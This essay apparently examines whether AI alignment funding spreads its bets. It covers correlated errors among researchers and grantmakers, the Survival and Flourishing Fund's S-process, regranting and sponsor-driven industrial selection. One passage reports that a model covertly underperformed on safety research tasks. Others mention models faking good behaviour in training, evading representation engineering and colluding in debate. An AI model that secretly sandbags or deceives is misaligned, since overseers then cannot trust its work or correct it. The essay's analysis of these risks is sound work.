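Three separate funders estimate an agenda's promise better than eight colleagues do, but they are hardly more likely to include someone who will back it. The researchers are the most likely to include a backer because there are so many of them, although a researcher who likes an unpopular agenda still needs a salary to work on it. The office's 45 per cent chance assumes that one grantmaker can approve a grant alone. If five of the eight have to agree, the chance drops to 12 per cent.

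### When approaches fail together

Now suppose that every agenda in a field relies on the assumption that a system which behaves well in training will also behave well in new situations. There is a 30 per cent chance that this is false, in which case every agenda fails. If it is true, each agenda has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. With twenty agendas, the chance that they all fail is

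0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7^20 ≈ 0.30

Each agenda has an overall 21 per cent chance of success. If twenty agendas each had this chance but shared no assumption, the probability that all of them failed would be 0.79^20, or about 0.009.

Adding agendas that rely on the same assumption soon stops helping. The probability that all of them fail is 0.32 with ten agendas and 0.30 with twenty. Replacing one of the twenty with an agenda that doesn't need the assumption lowers it to 0.27, even if that agenda has only a 10 per cent chance of success. If ten of the twenty relied on one assumption and the other ten on an unrelated, equally doubtful one, the probability would be 0.10.

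The assumption in this example resembles a real one. Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and judged that six of the techniques could fail if systems generalised dangerously from their training. The exception was Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid giving a system goals.

Three of the techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. All three fit into the way companies already train their models, which makes them cheap but exposes them to the same problems. For example, a system that learned early to fake good behaviour could undermine any of them.

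Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty. A deceptive system might evade it, but a debate might expose that system. Debate would fail if the two debaters colluded, whereas representation engineering doesn't depend on a second AI. Of the seven conditions, only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both.

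These judgements come from two people, who call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about iterated amplification, a technique in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. They rate it safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table mostly records whether a weakness exists rather than how likely it is to matter, so nobody can calculate a correlation from it.

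If Dung and Mai are roughly right, the techniques that add the least expense or reduce performance the least are also the ones that fail together. They count the fewest weaknesses in Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which are the most expensive or reduce performance the most, and they doubt that private AI companies will accept those drawbacks. Researchers at those companies could weigh criteria very differently and still mostly work on techniques that share a flaw.

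A funder who hedges has an advantage in noticing assumptions that different agendas share, because comparing those agendas is part of the job. A researcher choosing a project has little reason to ask what everyone else's projects assume. But the advantage disappears if the grantmakers all believe the shared assumption, since they won't see it as a risk.

### What surveys show about researchers

The available surveys show where experts disagree, but none gives a value for *r*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their knowledge of AI safety and their objections to it. They fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the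 idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

Clusters like these can make a big group equivalent to a very small one. If 200 people belong to two equal camps, with identical errors inside each camp and unrelated errors between them, they are equivalent to two judges under the formula. Alignment researchers may share more of their errors than AI experts in general do, because people who see AI as an ordinary tool have less reason to enter the field. Most alignment researchers may therefore come from one of the two camps.

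The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities comes closer to what a funder needs. It asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. They generally rated monitoring and early warning of risks well. They disagreed most about areas that involve building safety mechanisms rather than evaluating risks. They also disagreed about several areas of basic theory, especially over whether progress was possible. Three of the ten most disputed areas concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure.

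This is mildly encouraging for emergent spread, because the experts differ about safeguards, and a working safeguard is more useful than agreement that an AI is dangerous. But people who disagree about one area may agree about most others. To estimate how similar the experts' views are, someone would have to compare each pair's ratings across many areas.

Even that would only measure whether they hold the same opinions. Two experts who both rate an agenda highly may both be right. To measure whether their errors are correlated, we would need to know who was wrong, and in alignment we may not know that for years.

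In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers predicted the community's overall views of different research directions very accurately. They also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, which AE Studio takes as a reason to pursue neglected approaches. Knowing what colleagues think makes it easier to follow the crowd and to guess which projects will impress future employers, though it doesn't mean agreeing with them.

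Other surveys are less useful here. Most of the 14 researchers polled for *What is the alignment community thinking* focus on risks of extreme suffering, so they can't represent the field. The organiser of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* thought that leaders held a wide range of views. But many respondents were attending the same event, and a reader worried that the event's memos had influenced their answers. The organiser thought the effect was real but probably small, because many had likely answered before reading the memos.

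Counts of who works on what are a poor substitute for surveys. The *Shallow review*'s headcounts show that work is concentrated, but they don't show whether people reached the same conclusion independently, copied each other or took the jobs on offer. Shared training may also make researchers' judgements more alike. MATS fellows with the same mentor probably learn to see the same problems as important, but no study has compared their later judgements with those of people who trained elsewhere.

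### How conversation wears away differences

Researchers who start with different opinions may lose them by talking to each other. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that a scientific community needs its members to disagree for a while, but not forever. One of his examples is the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and Marshall and Warren revived it decades later. The study's staining method was poor at detecting the bacteria. If fewer people had heard about the result, or some had been slower to believe it, someone might have looked again sooner.

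In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks best and shares the result with their contacts. Everyone then updates their beliefs on the results they have seen, following the rules of probability. If everyone hears every result at once, a few unlucky early results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but more often end up with the better method.

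In a simplified version, suppose an old method works half the time and a new one works 60 per cent of the time. One team tries the new method ten times and drops it if it succeeds fewer than five times, which happens 17 per cent of the time. If the whole field follows that team, it makes the same mistake just as often. If three teams each run ten trials and decide independently, all three drop the new method only 0.5 per cent of the time.

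Pooling all thirty results before anyone decides would also help, but the field would still reject the new method about 10 per cent of the time. Keeping the teams separate works better because a single team with lucky results can keep the new method in use. However, one or two unlucky teams may go on using the worse method when a colleague could have corrected them.

Zollman found that scientists with very strong initial beliefs can also preserve diversity, since it takes a lot of evidence to change their minds. But a community that combines strong beliefs with poor communication may take far too long to agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that limited communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, either because the methods are nearly equally good, there are few scientists, or each experiment produces little data.

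Alignment research arguably meets those conditions, but that doesn't make withholding results a good policy. In *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) compared the ways of preserving diversity that such models suggest, and considered which ones real communities could ethically and practically use. They stress that whatever keeps scientists exploring can also stop them from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. If one team learned that a popular safety method didn't work, hiding this from other teams to preserve diversity could be dangerous. A funder can preserve some diversity openly by paying one group to continue for another two years after a disappointing result.

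The scientists in Zollman's model also differ only in their evidence and starting beliefs, so enough shared evidence makes them all agree. Researchers who weigh criteria differently can share all their evidence and still choose different work, and in Michelini and Osorio's model, open communication helped such communities. How much conversation could reduce emergent spread therefore depends on why researchers disagree. If they disagree mainly because they have read different papers, a few conferences could remove most of the spread, but it should last longer if some care more about testability and others about future systems.

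### The same AI models in many projects

Researchers who never meet can still use the same AI model. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and follow-up papers engaged with each other 22 per cent less. One explanation is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so it draws people towards established questions.

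A narrowing of under 5 per cent is modest, and the study covers decades of machine learning, mostly from before today's chatbots. It doesn't show what happens when researchers ask the same few models for ideas or let them run whole projects. The effect could be stronger then, because the models would influence which ideas people consider as well as how they pursue them.

Switching to a different company's model may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A second model still catches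 some of the first one's mistakes, but it is less useful than a second independent reader.

One model's quirks can also affect many safety projects at once. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models quietly did worse work on some safety research, apparently in connection with ethical doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

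This kind of error undermines both ways of spreading bets, because agendas that rest on different theories can still depend on the same flawed model. A funder could reduce the risk by paying some teams to check important results with different models and others to check them by hand.

### Are grantmakers more alike than researchers?

There is even less evidence about grantmakers. Apparently no one has published a survey in which a large sample of them rated the same agendas independently, so any value of *r* for them is a guess.

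Grantmakers are probably more likely than researchers to make the same mistake. AI safety grantmakers are few enough to know each other, and they use the same people as references. Those who work for the same funder also have to agree on a budget. A researcher who privately thinks a colleague's favourite agenda is hopeless can work on something else, while a grantmaker who disagrees may have to persuade a manager first.

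People also serve on several panels and move between judging and applying, so the number of panels overstates the number of independent opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publicly named six of its twelve evaluators in 2024, and three of the six returned in 2025. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was an evaluator in 2025, when his institute was also a recipient. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and experienced people may judge better.

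Researchers are probably the safer choice if the main worry is that everyone will dismiss the same good agenda. Grantmakers may be better at noticing that twenty popular agendas share an assumption, if they look for it and are willing to doubt it.

### How the S-process works

Some funders try to keep several judgements separate while drawing on one pool of money. The best-documented method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round that recommended $34.33 million in grants:

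1. Organisations apply, and the fund recruits evaluators, whom it calls recommenders.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for an applicant at each level of funding.
3. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, to decide how much money each of them should direct.
5. Software works out where the money would go, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

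A small example shows why this differs from a committee vote. Three recommenders each direct $200,000, and they take turns to allocate $100,000. They give these scores to the first $100,000 for each project:

| Project | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Debate | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each recommender's score for a project drops by 2 for every $100,000 the project has received from anyone, but never below 0. In the first round, the first recommender funds interpretability, the second funds debate and the third funds agent foundations. In the next round, the first recommender scores interpretability at 8 and debate at 5, so they give interpretability another $100,000. The other two also return to their first choices, and each project ends up with $200,000.

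A committee that averaged the scores would start with 7.3 for interpretability, 6.3 for debate and 2 for agent foundations. As it spent the $600,000, the scores of the first two would fall, but never far enough for agent foundations to be funded next. Interpretability and debate would get $300,000 each, and agent foundations would get nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the process intentionally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes, so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. The fund gives the average some influence through a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which directed about 10 per cent of the money in 2025.

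Letting one enthusiast decide also makes it easier to fund something harmful. If each of twelve independent recommenders has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a dangerous project, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them will. That chance would be lower if they tended to make the same mistakes. Recommenders can publicly object to a grant, as at least two did in 2024 for the Charter Cities Institute, but it was still recommended $119,000. The main protection is the funder's final check, which depends on one person.

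### Does it keep the errors apart?

Since 2024 the fund has run two special tracks alongside its main one, for projects that promote what it calls fairness and freedom. According to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026), each special track has its own recommenders, who focus on those values. That should make some judgements more independent, and the published tables, which list 80 grants for 2024 and 88 for 2025, allow a rough check.

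| Grants recommended by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The synthetic mean only | 3 | 0 |
| One track | 54 | 33 |
| Two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| All three tracks | 3 | 9 |

In 2024 about two thirds of the grants had support from only one track, so a panel that required all the tracks to agree would have rejected them. By 2025 that share had fallen to 38 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that recommenders had "crossed track boundaries substantially". Recommenders on the freedom track directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million.

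More overlap doesn't prove that the recommenders had become more alike. The 2025 round had much more money, so each track could support more projects. A track may also have given nothing to a project its recommenders liked because another track had already given enough. For instance, the freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the main track only $46,000, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether the main track's recommenders thought less of it.

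The tables also leave out the applications that all twelve recommenders rejected. If the recommenders shared a blind spot, the projects they missed would be among those applications, and the funded grants could still look varied.

The process may also reduce differences between recommenders before they settle on final scores. They vote on which topics to discuss and can revise their scores until the end of the last meeting. Discussion can correct a factual mistake, but it can also let one confident person persuade everybody. Recommenders have both initial and final scores, so the fund could check whether discussion brings them closer together. Comparing the initial scores with each other would also give the first real estimate of how strongly grantmakers' opinions are correlated.

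Heavy workloads also push recommenders towards agreement. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that more than 200 applications remained in the fund's 2026 round after an initial filter. The fund expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours, and he spent longer but still found it impossible to keep track of so many projects. Recommenders with that much to read will naturally lean on each other's notes, or on AI.

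One of the people involved said in a comment on the announcement of Lightcone Commons that the fund had already built AI into the 2026 process in roughly five to ten ways. One tool checked recommenders' notes against seven features of notes that had been useful before, and suggested improvements. The suggestions were optional, but if every recommender gets the same advice about what a useful note contains, they may start to look for the same things in applicants.

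### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets each of them make grants, ideally without consulting the others. Eight regrantors who decide alone are more likely to fund an unpopular agenda than eight colleagues who need a majority, because one supporter is enough. Regrantors can also act quickly and get to know applicants whom a large funder would never meet.

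In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced a platform that combines regranting with the S-process. A regrantor who thinks a project can't wait might give it $10,000 immediately. If the project wins money in the next regular round, the $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. Habryka encourages funders to give more money to regrantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly, and to partially refund those whose choices nearly succeeded.

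Refilling regrantors' budgets when a panel likes the projects they backed rewards good judgement, but it also rewards agreeing with the panel. Regrantors who back projects the panel dislikes soon run out of money, so after several rounds, those still making grants could come to resemble the panel. A funder who wants them to stay different could refill some budgets for a fixed number of years regardless of what the panel thinks.

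Giving money to a large organisation for regranting may not spread judgement across more people. Mowshowitz expects many new donors to choose conservative, bureaucratic regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". He was about to work as an evaluator for the alternative he was recommending, but his concern makes sense, because ten donors who give to the same organisation all rely on the same judges.

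Habryka's platform could have the same problem. It lets several funders see the same applications and pay the same evaluators, and they split the cost of any project they all want in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. No funder can veto another's choice, so a project needs only one supporter with enough money.

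The expected funders for the first round included Tallinn, with $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient Giving, with about $5 million. The Long Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund were each expected to give about $2 million, but Caleb Parikh runs both and was also one of the evaluators. If three funders who once counted as 2.5 independent judges all follow the same evaluator, they count as only one independent judge. To prevent this, the platform lets funders bring their own evaluators or choose projects themselves. Habryka estimates that choosing projects themselves takes funders about 50 hours per round, compared with two or three hours if they already have an evaluator they trust.

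## Whether those who pay can steer a diverse field

A field can have many independent researchers and several independent funders and still drift towards the conclusion its richest sponsor prefers. People usually suspect corruption, in which a scientist takes a company's money and then, perhaps without noticing, goes easy on its product. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a drift in which the money changes no scientist's judgement. Researchers already disagree about methods, and the sponsor pays the ones whose methods suit it. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and it requires three conditions:

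- Diversity: researchers honestly use different methods.
- Rewards for output: people who produce more gain influence and train more of the next generation.
- Selective funding: the sponsor can choose whom to pay.

### The antiarrhythmic drugs

Arrhythmias are irregular heartbeats, and they often precede heart attacks. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing them with drugs might save lives. He warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group tested drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle had more faith in the drugs and counted arrhythmias instead, which takes days or weeks and costs far less.

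Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more strictly, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published a lot. The companies also arranged for him to chair a conference on how the FDA, the US drug regulator, should judge such drugs. Counting arrhythmias slowly became the normal method, even among researchers with no company money. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies.

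A large trial that began in 1987 finally counted deaths. After about ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking either of two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (figures reproduced in Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). By then doctors had prescribed the drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths, possibly hundreds of thousands. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, Thomas Moore, who wrote a book on the disaster, thought the drugs had killed more Americans than combat had in wars such as Korea and Vietnam.

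Some of the conduct in this case was worse than industrial selection. Leefmann, drawing on Holman's later work, reports that Morganroth prevented critical discussion at the conference and that companies published the same favourable studies several times. In a 1980 trial of a related drug, nine of the 49 patients given the drug died, compared with one in the placebo group, but nobody published the results until 1993. We therefore can't tell from this case how much harm selection alone would have done. Holman and Bruner built a simulation to test whether selection could bias a field in which every researcher is honest.

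### Twenty honest researchers

The simulation extends Zollman's model, in which scientists test whichever of two options looks better and share their results. Here one option is to give no drug, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and the other is to give the drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. There are 20 researchers, and Holman and Bruner add three features:

- Each researcher has their own way of measuring success, so their results for each option vary around a personal average that may be higher or lower than the true rate.
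- Researchers run different numbers of trials, from 50 to 100 a round.
- In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs but learns a method from someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs a lot of trials.

The sponsor, which sells the drug, pays anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The payment lets that person run 20 or 100 more trials a round but never affects what they believe or how they measure.

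The sponsor needs diversity to find researchers who qualify for its money. If the methods' success rates for the drug have a standard deviation of one percentage point, only about one researcher in 740 would qualify, so the sponsor would probably find nobody among the 20. If the standard deviation is three points, about three of the 20 would qualify, and if it is six points, about six would. If three researchers qualify and each gets 100 extra trials, they would run about 29 per cent of the field's trials instead of 15 per cent, and train roughly the same share of newcomers.

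In the simulation, the more the sponsor paid, the less likely the researchers were to agree on the better option. Diversity also did harm without a sponsor, because some methods made the drug look better than no drug, and those results misled the other researchers. When all the researchers measured success the same way, the sponsor had no effect.

A sponsor can influence such a field without anyone in it using a bad method. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that scientists may have chosen different questions, some of which tend to produce results the sponsor likes. The effect is stronger if the sponsor also publicises only the favourable results. In *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, Schöppl (2025) simulated sponsors who steer research towards uninformative experiments or release only misleading results. He found industry influence a plausible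 threat even under very optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

### When a second funder makes it worse

In Holman and Bruner's model, adding a funder with no interest in the drug makes the field less reliable, though it seems the obvious remedy. This funder, based on the US National Science Foundation, supports every researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round.

This happens because the public funder treats trials that the sponsor paid for as evidence of the researcher's merit. Researchers' own output is spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, and the public grant requires 75, so half of those without a sponsor qualify. Those who get 20 extra trials from the sponsor need only 55 of their own, which 90 per cent of researchers can manage. Public money therefore goes disproportionately to people the sponsor has already chosen. Many of the company-funded researchers in the antiarrhythmic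 case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

If the public funder ignores the trials that the sponsor paid for, half of each group qualifies, and the field becomes significantly more likely to choose the better option. But the funder then has to know which trials those are. Holman and Bruner assume that it does, whereas real funders depend on researchers to disclose who paid.

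An alignment funder could make the same mistake by rewarding citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more than other AI papers. Some of that gap may reflect better work, or the computing power that made the work possible. A funder who treats citations purely as a sign of talent will still give more money to people the companies already support.

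### A sponsor that has to learn whom to pay

In Holman and Bruner's model, the sponsor knows exactly how favourable each researcher's method is, which no real company could know. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) asks whether a sponsor can still steer the field when it has to find out which methods are favourable.

In their model, 100 scientists test a true hypothesis that the sponsor wants people to reject. On average, a scientist's experiments support the hypothesis 55 per cent of the time, and in a more diverse group, individuals vary more widely around that figure. The sponsor starts out knowing nothing about the scientists. It pays some of them, sees what they report, and becomes more likely to pay those who produced welcome results. It also chooses at random half of the time, because otherwise it would commit itself to scientists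 who had produced those results by luck. A real sponsor's early grants could therefore look open-minded.

The sponsor still succeeded over 400 rounds, and did so more easily when the field was more diverse. With enough diversity, it could move the scientists to the false conclusion. When a second funder paid scientists at random, the sponsor needed a more diverse field to succeed. In some runs with both funders, though, the scientists never fully agreed on the truth.

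The more scientists' success rates vary, the more of them have methods that usually give the wrong answer. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, fewer than one scientist in 100 has such a method. If it is ten points, about 31 do. A sponsor who paid only those 31 would get a literature in which 56 per cent of experiments supported the false conclusion. If a second funder then paid for the same number of experiments by 31 scientists chosen at random, just under 51 per cent of all the experiments would still support it. If the second funder paid 50 scientists, the figure would fall to just over 49 per cent. In this example, random funding has to be larger than the sponsor's to put the false conclusion in the minority.

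Random funding also works only because the average scientist in the model is right more often than wrong. If a field's usual methods were misleading, funding scientists at random would reproduce the error. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto didn't test a funder who rewards merit, and they want more modelling of the drawbacks of random funding before anyone commits to it. In a partial lottery, a sponsor's favourites may also be well placed to pass the quality check.

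### What this does to the two kinds of spread

Kuhn wanted researchers to weigh criteria differently so that some of them would back an unpopular theory. A sponsor can use the same differences to steer a field by funding only researchers who already favour its preferred agenda. In the earlier example, 37.5 per cent of researchers chose agenda A and the rest chose B. Suppose a company likes A and pays enough for A's researchers to publish twice as much as the others, and that newcomers learn their criteria from existing researchers in proportion to how much each publishes. A then has 55 per cent of the field after one complete turnover of staff, 71 per cent after two and 83 per cent after three. This happens without anyone changing their mind, so each researcher could truthfully say that the money never influenced them.

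This doesn't mean that researchers should all think alike. In both models, a field without diversity does well because its shared method is assumed to be accurate. If everyone in a real field already used the sponsor's preferred method, the sponsor wouldn't need to steer them. The diversity in the models is also a worse kind than Kuhn's, because researchers in the models differ in how wrong they are about one question, whereas researchers who weigh testability against scope differently may all be using sound criteria. But alignment researchers often can't tell which kind of diversity they have.

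A funder who hedges on purpose can notice that A is growing and undo the drift by paying for B. This fails if the hedger judges agendas by output, as Holman and Bruner's public funder did. It also fails to the extent that the hedger shares the sponsor's interest, because the hedger may then see A's growth as good news.

### What AI companies want from alignment research

The drug companies wanted doctors to believe one thing, but AI companies' interests in alignment are more mixed, since a model that does what its users ask is also a better product. They therefore pay for a great deal of alignment work, including the large training teams that dominate the field's headcount. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corporate safety research as favouring alignment and pre-release testing over problems that appear in use, such as bias.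 *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests a motive, which is that companies may not want to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt sales or bring regulation.

This bias brings money into alignment as a whole, but someone who wants several agendas would worry about which ones benefit. A company has good reasons to prefer cheap techniques that don't delay a release, and Dung and Mai tentatively judged that several of the cheap ones share almost all their weaknesses. Companies could therefore select agendas that fail together, even if they don't mean to and everyone they hire is honest. They also have much less to gain from work that might lead to the conclusion that nobody should build a certain system.

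Some evidence suggests that the companies paying for research have limited control over it. Leo Gao at OpenAI and the team at Google DeepMind took opposite sides over interpretability, so working for an AI company doesn't settle which agenda a researcher prefers. Both companies have also published unwelcome results, OpenAI about its model's poor work on safety research and Google DeepMind about its sparse autoencoders.

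Company money also reaches researchers outside the companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute runs this pooled fund of over £27 million. Pooling the money under a government body should weaken each backer's control over individual grants. But no one has published how much each backer gave, so a funder couldn't accurately discount the company money.

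Some funding conditions openly reflect a sponsor's interests. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research. Startups that sell AI training data can't apply, presumably because they compete with Mercor.

### Funders with a stake in the companies

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the foundation's team for grants on AI risks, whose priorities include the safety of AI models. According to Manifund, as of 1 November 2026 the foundation had no way for AI safety researchers to apply and hadn't published a list of the grants it had been finalising in June, so outsiders can't yet check whether it funds research that OpenAI might dislike.

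Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could create a similar problem. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. About half of the employees take part in a programme that matches donations of shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The company says that about a fifth of its stock will go to public benefit, including a new company-owned fund that still needs shareholders' approval. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) mentions addressing job losses as one possible use of that fund, so much of this money may have nothing to do with alignment.

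The donors' interest is clearest when they fund groups that inspect Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that companies pay for outside reviews and requires that its own reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of the policy, has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares might still depend on donors who do.

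Karnofsky illustrates how closely connected the field is. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reports, and now works at Anthropic, whose president is his wife. He argues for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Critics see motivated reasoning in this, but someone with no shares could reasonably hold the same view. If donors who share this view fund researchers who already hold it, the result will be industrial selection even if everyone is sincere.

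Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to update a list of relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team can then recommend an independent reviewer or take someone off a grant, and staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. These are sensible rules against favouritism, but they define a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and their work, and they don't deal with what the organisation's main donors own.

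Those donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate of at most 0.8 per cent of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has said they didn't literally go to Coefficient Giving. Donating the stake removes the private motive, but an institutional one remains because a charitable foundation also has more to give when its shares rise.

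Coefficient Giving has since addressed the institutional problem. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would by default give their shares in the AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that funding for AI policy stays independent of those companies' fortunes. This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because it removes the financial interest. It is unclear from Manifund's summary of the policy whether it applies to the older Anthropic stake.

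### Influence on record and influence that is only possible

The clearest documented control is over publication. UA.News' *Anthropic предоставила METR доступ уровня сотрудников* describes three levels of outside evaluation that Anthropic has created. Organisations at the lowest level need the company's permission to publish their results. One of them, SecureBio, checks for biological risks, and there are good reasons not to publish everything about how a model could help someone make a weapon. But the company could also refuse permission to publish an embarrassing result.

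Funders outside the companies also use their discretion for reasons unrelated to research. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, over public statements that it considered contrary to its values. This is a documented case of a funder influencing who gets paid, but nothing suggests that the withdrawal served an AI company.

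Other accusations remain unproven. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her organisation because Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests. It could also have refused because it disagreed with the group's approach or thought its plans were weak. A widely shared post in September 2026 accused Moskovitz of using his Anthropic shares to support friendly evaluators and journalists, but Protos, which reported on the post, hadn't verified the claim. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

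Apparently nobody has documented an alignment researcher losing a grant because of an unwelcome finding, as Winkle did. This is some evidence against crude pressure, but much weaker evidence against industrial selection, which produces no cancelled contracts or whistleblowers if the sponsor chose its researchers well.

### Access, disclosure and grants to critics

The best defence of company involvement is that researchers need the companies' models. About 90 per cent of notable AI models came from industry in 2024, so a researcher who refused all contact with companies might spend years studying outdated systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also stresses industry's access to talented researchers and large-scale data on how people use AI, but the experts interviewed for it worried about the rigour and neutrality of industry research. One interviewee responds by paying for student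 fellowships at universities.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, has tried to get access to AI companies' systems without taking their money. It refuses funding from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, but accepts access to their models and large amounts of free usage, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Since October 2026, six of its staff have had access to Anthropic's internal systems similar to what the company's own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

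This is a real gain in independence, but access can influence research in the same way as money. In Holman and Bruner's model, the sponsor's payment lets a researcher run more trials, and free use of a powerful AI model does the same. METR is so far the only organisation at the highest level, and Anthropic's chief executive had proposed it for the role. He may well have picked the best evaluator available, but removing the selection effect would require someone other than the company to decide who gets access.

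Disclosure lets other funders discount sponsored work, as Holman and Bruner's remedy requires. But people often disclose too little. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI policy had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Transformer, by contrast, disclosed in its article on Anthropic's donors that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Disclosure alone still does little against industrial selection. A cardiologist who knew about Morganroth's funding could have read his trials closely and found honest work that measured the wrong thing.

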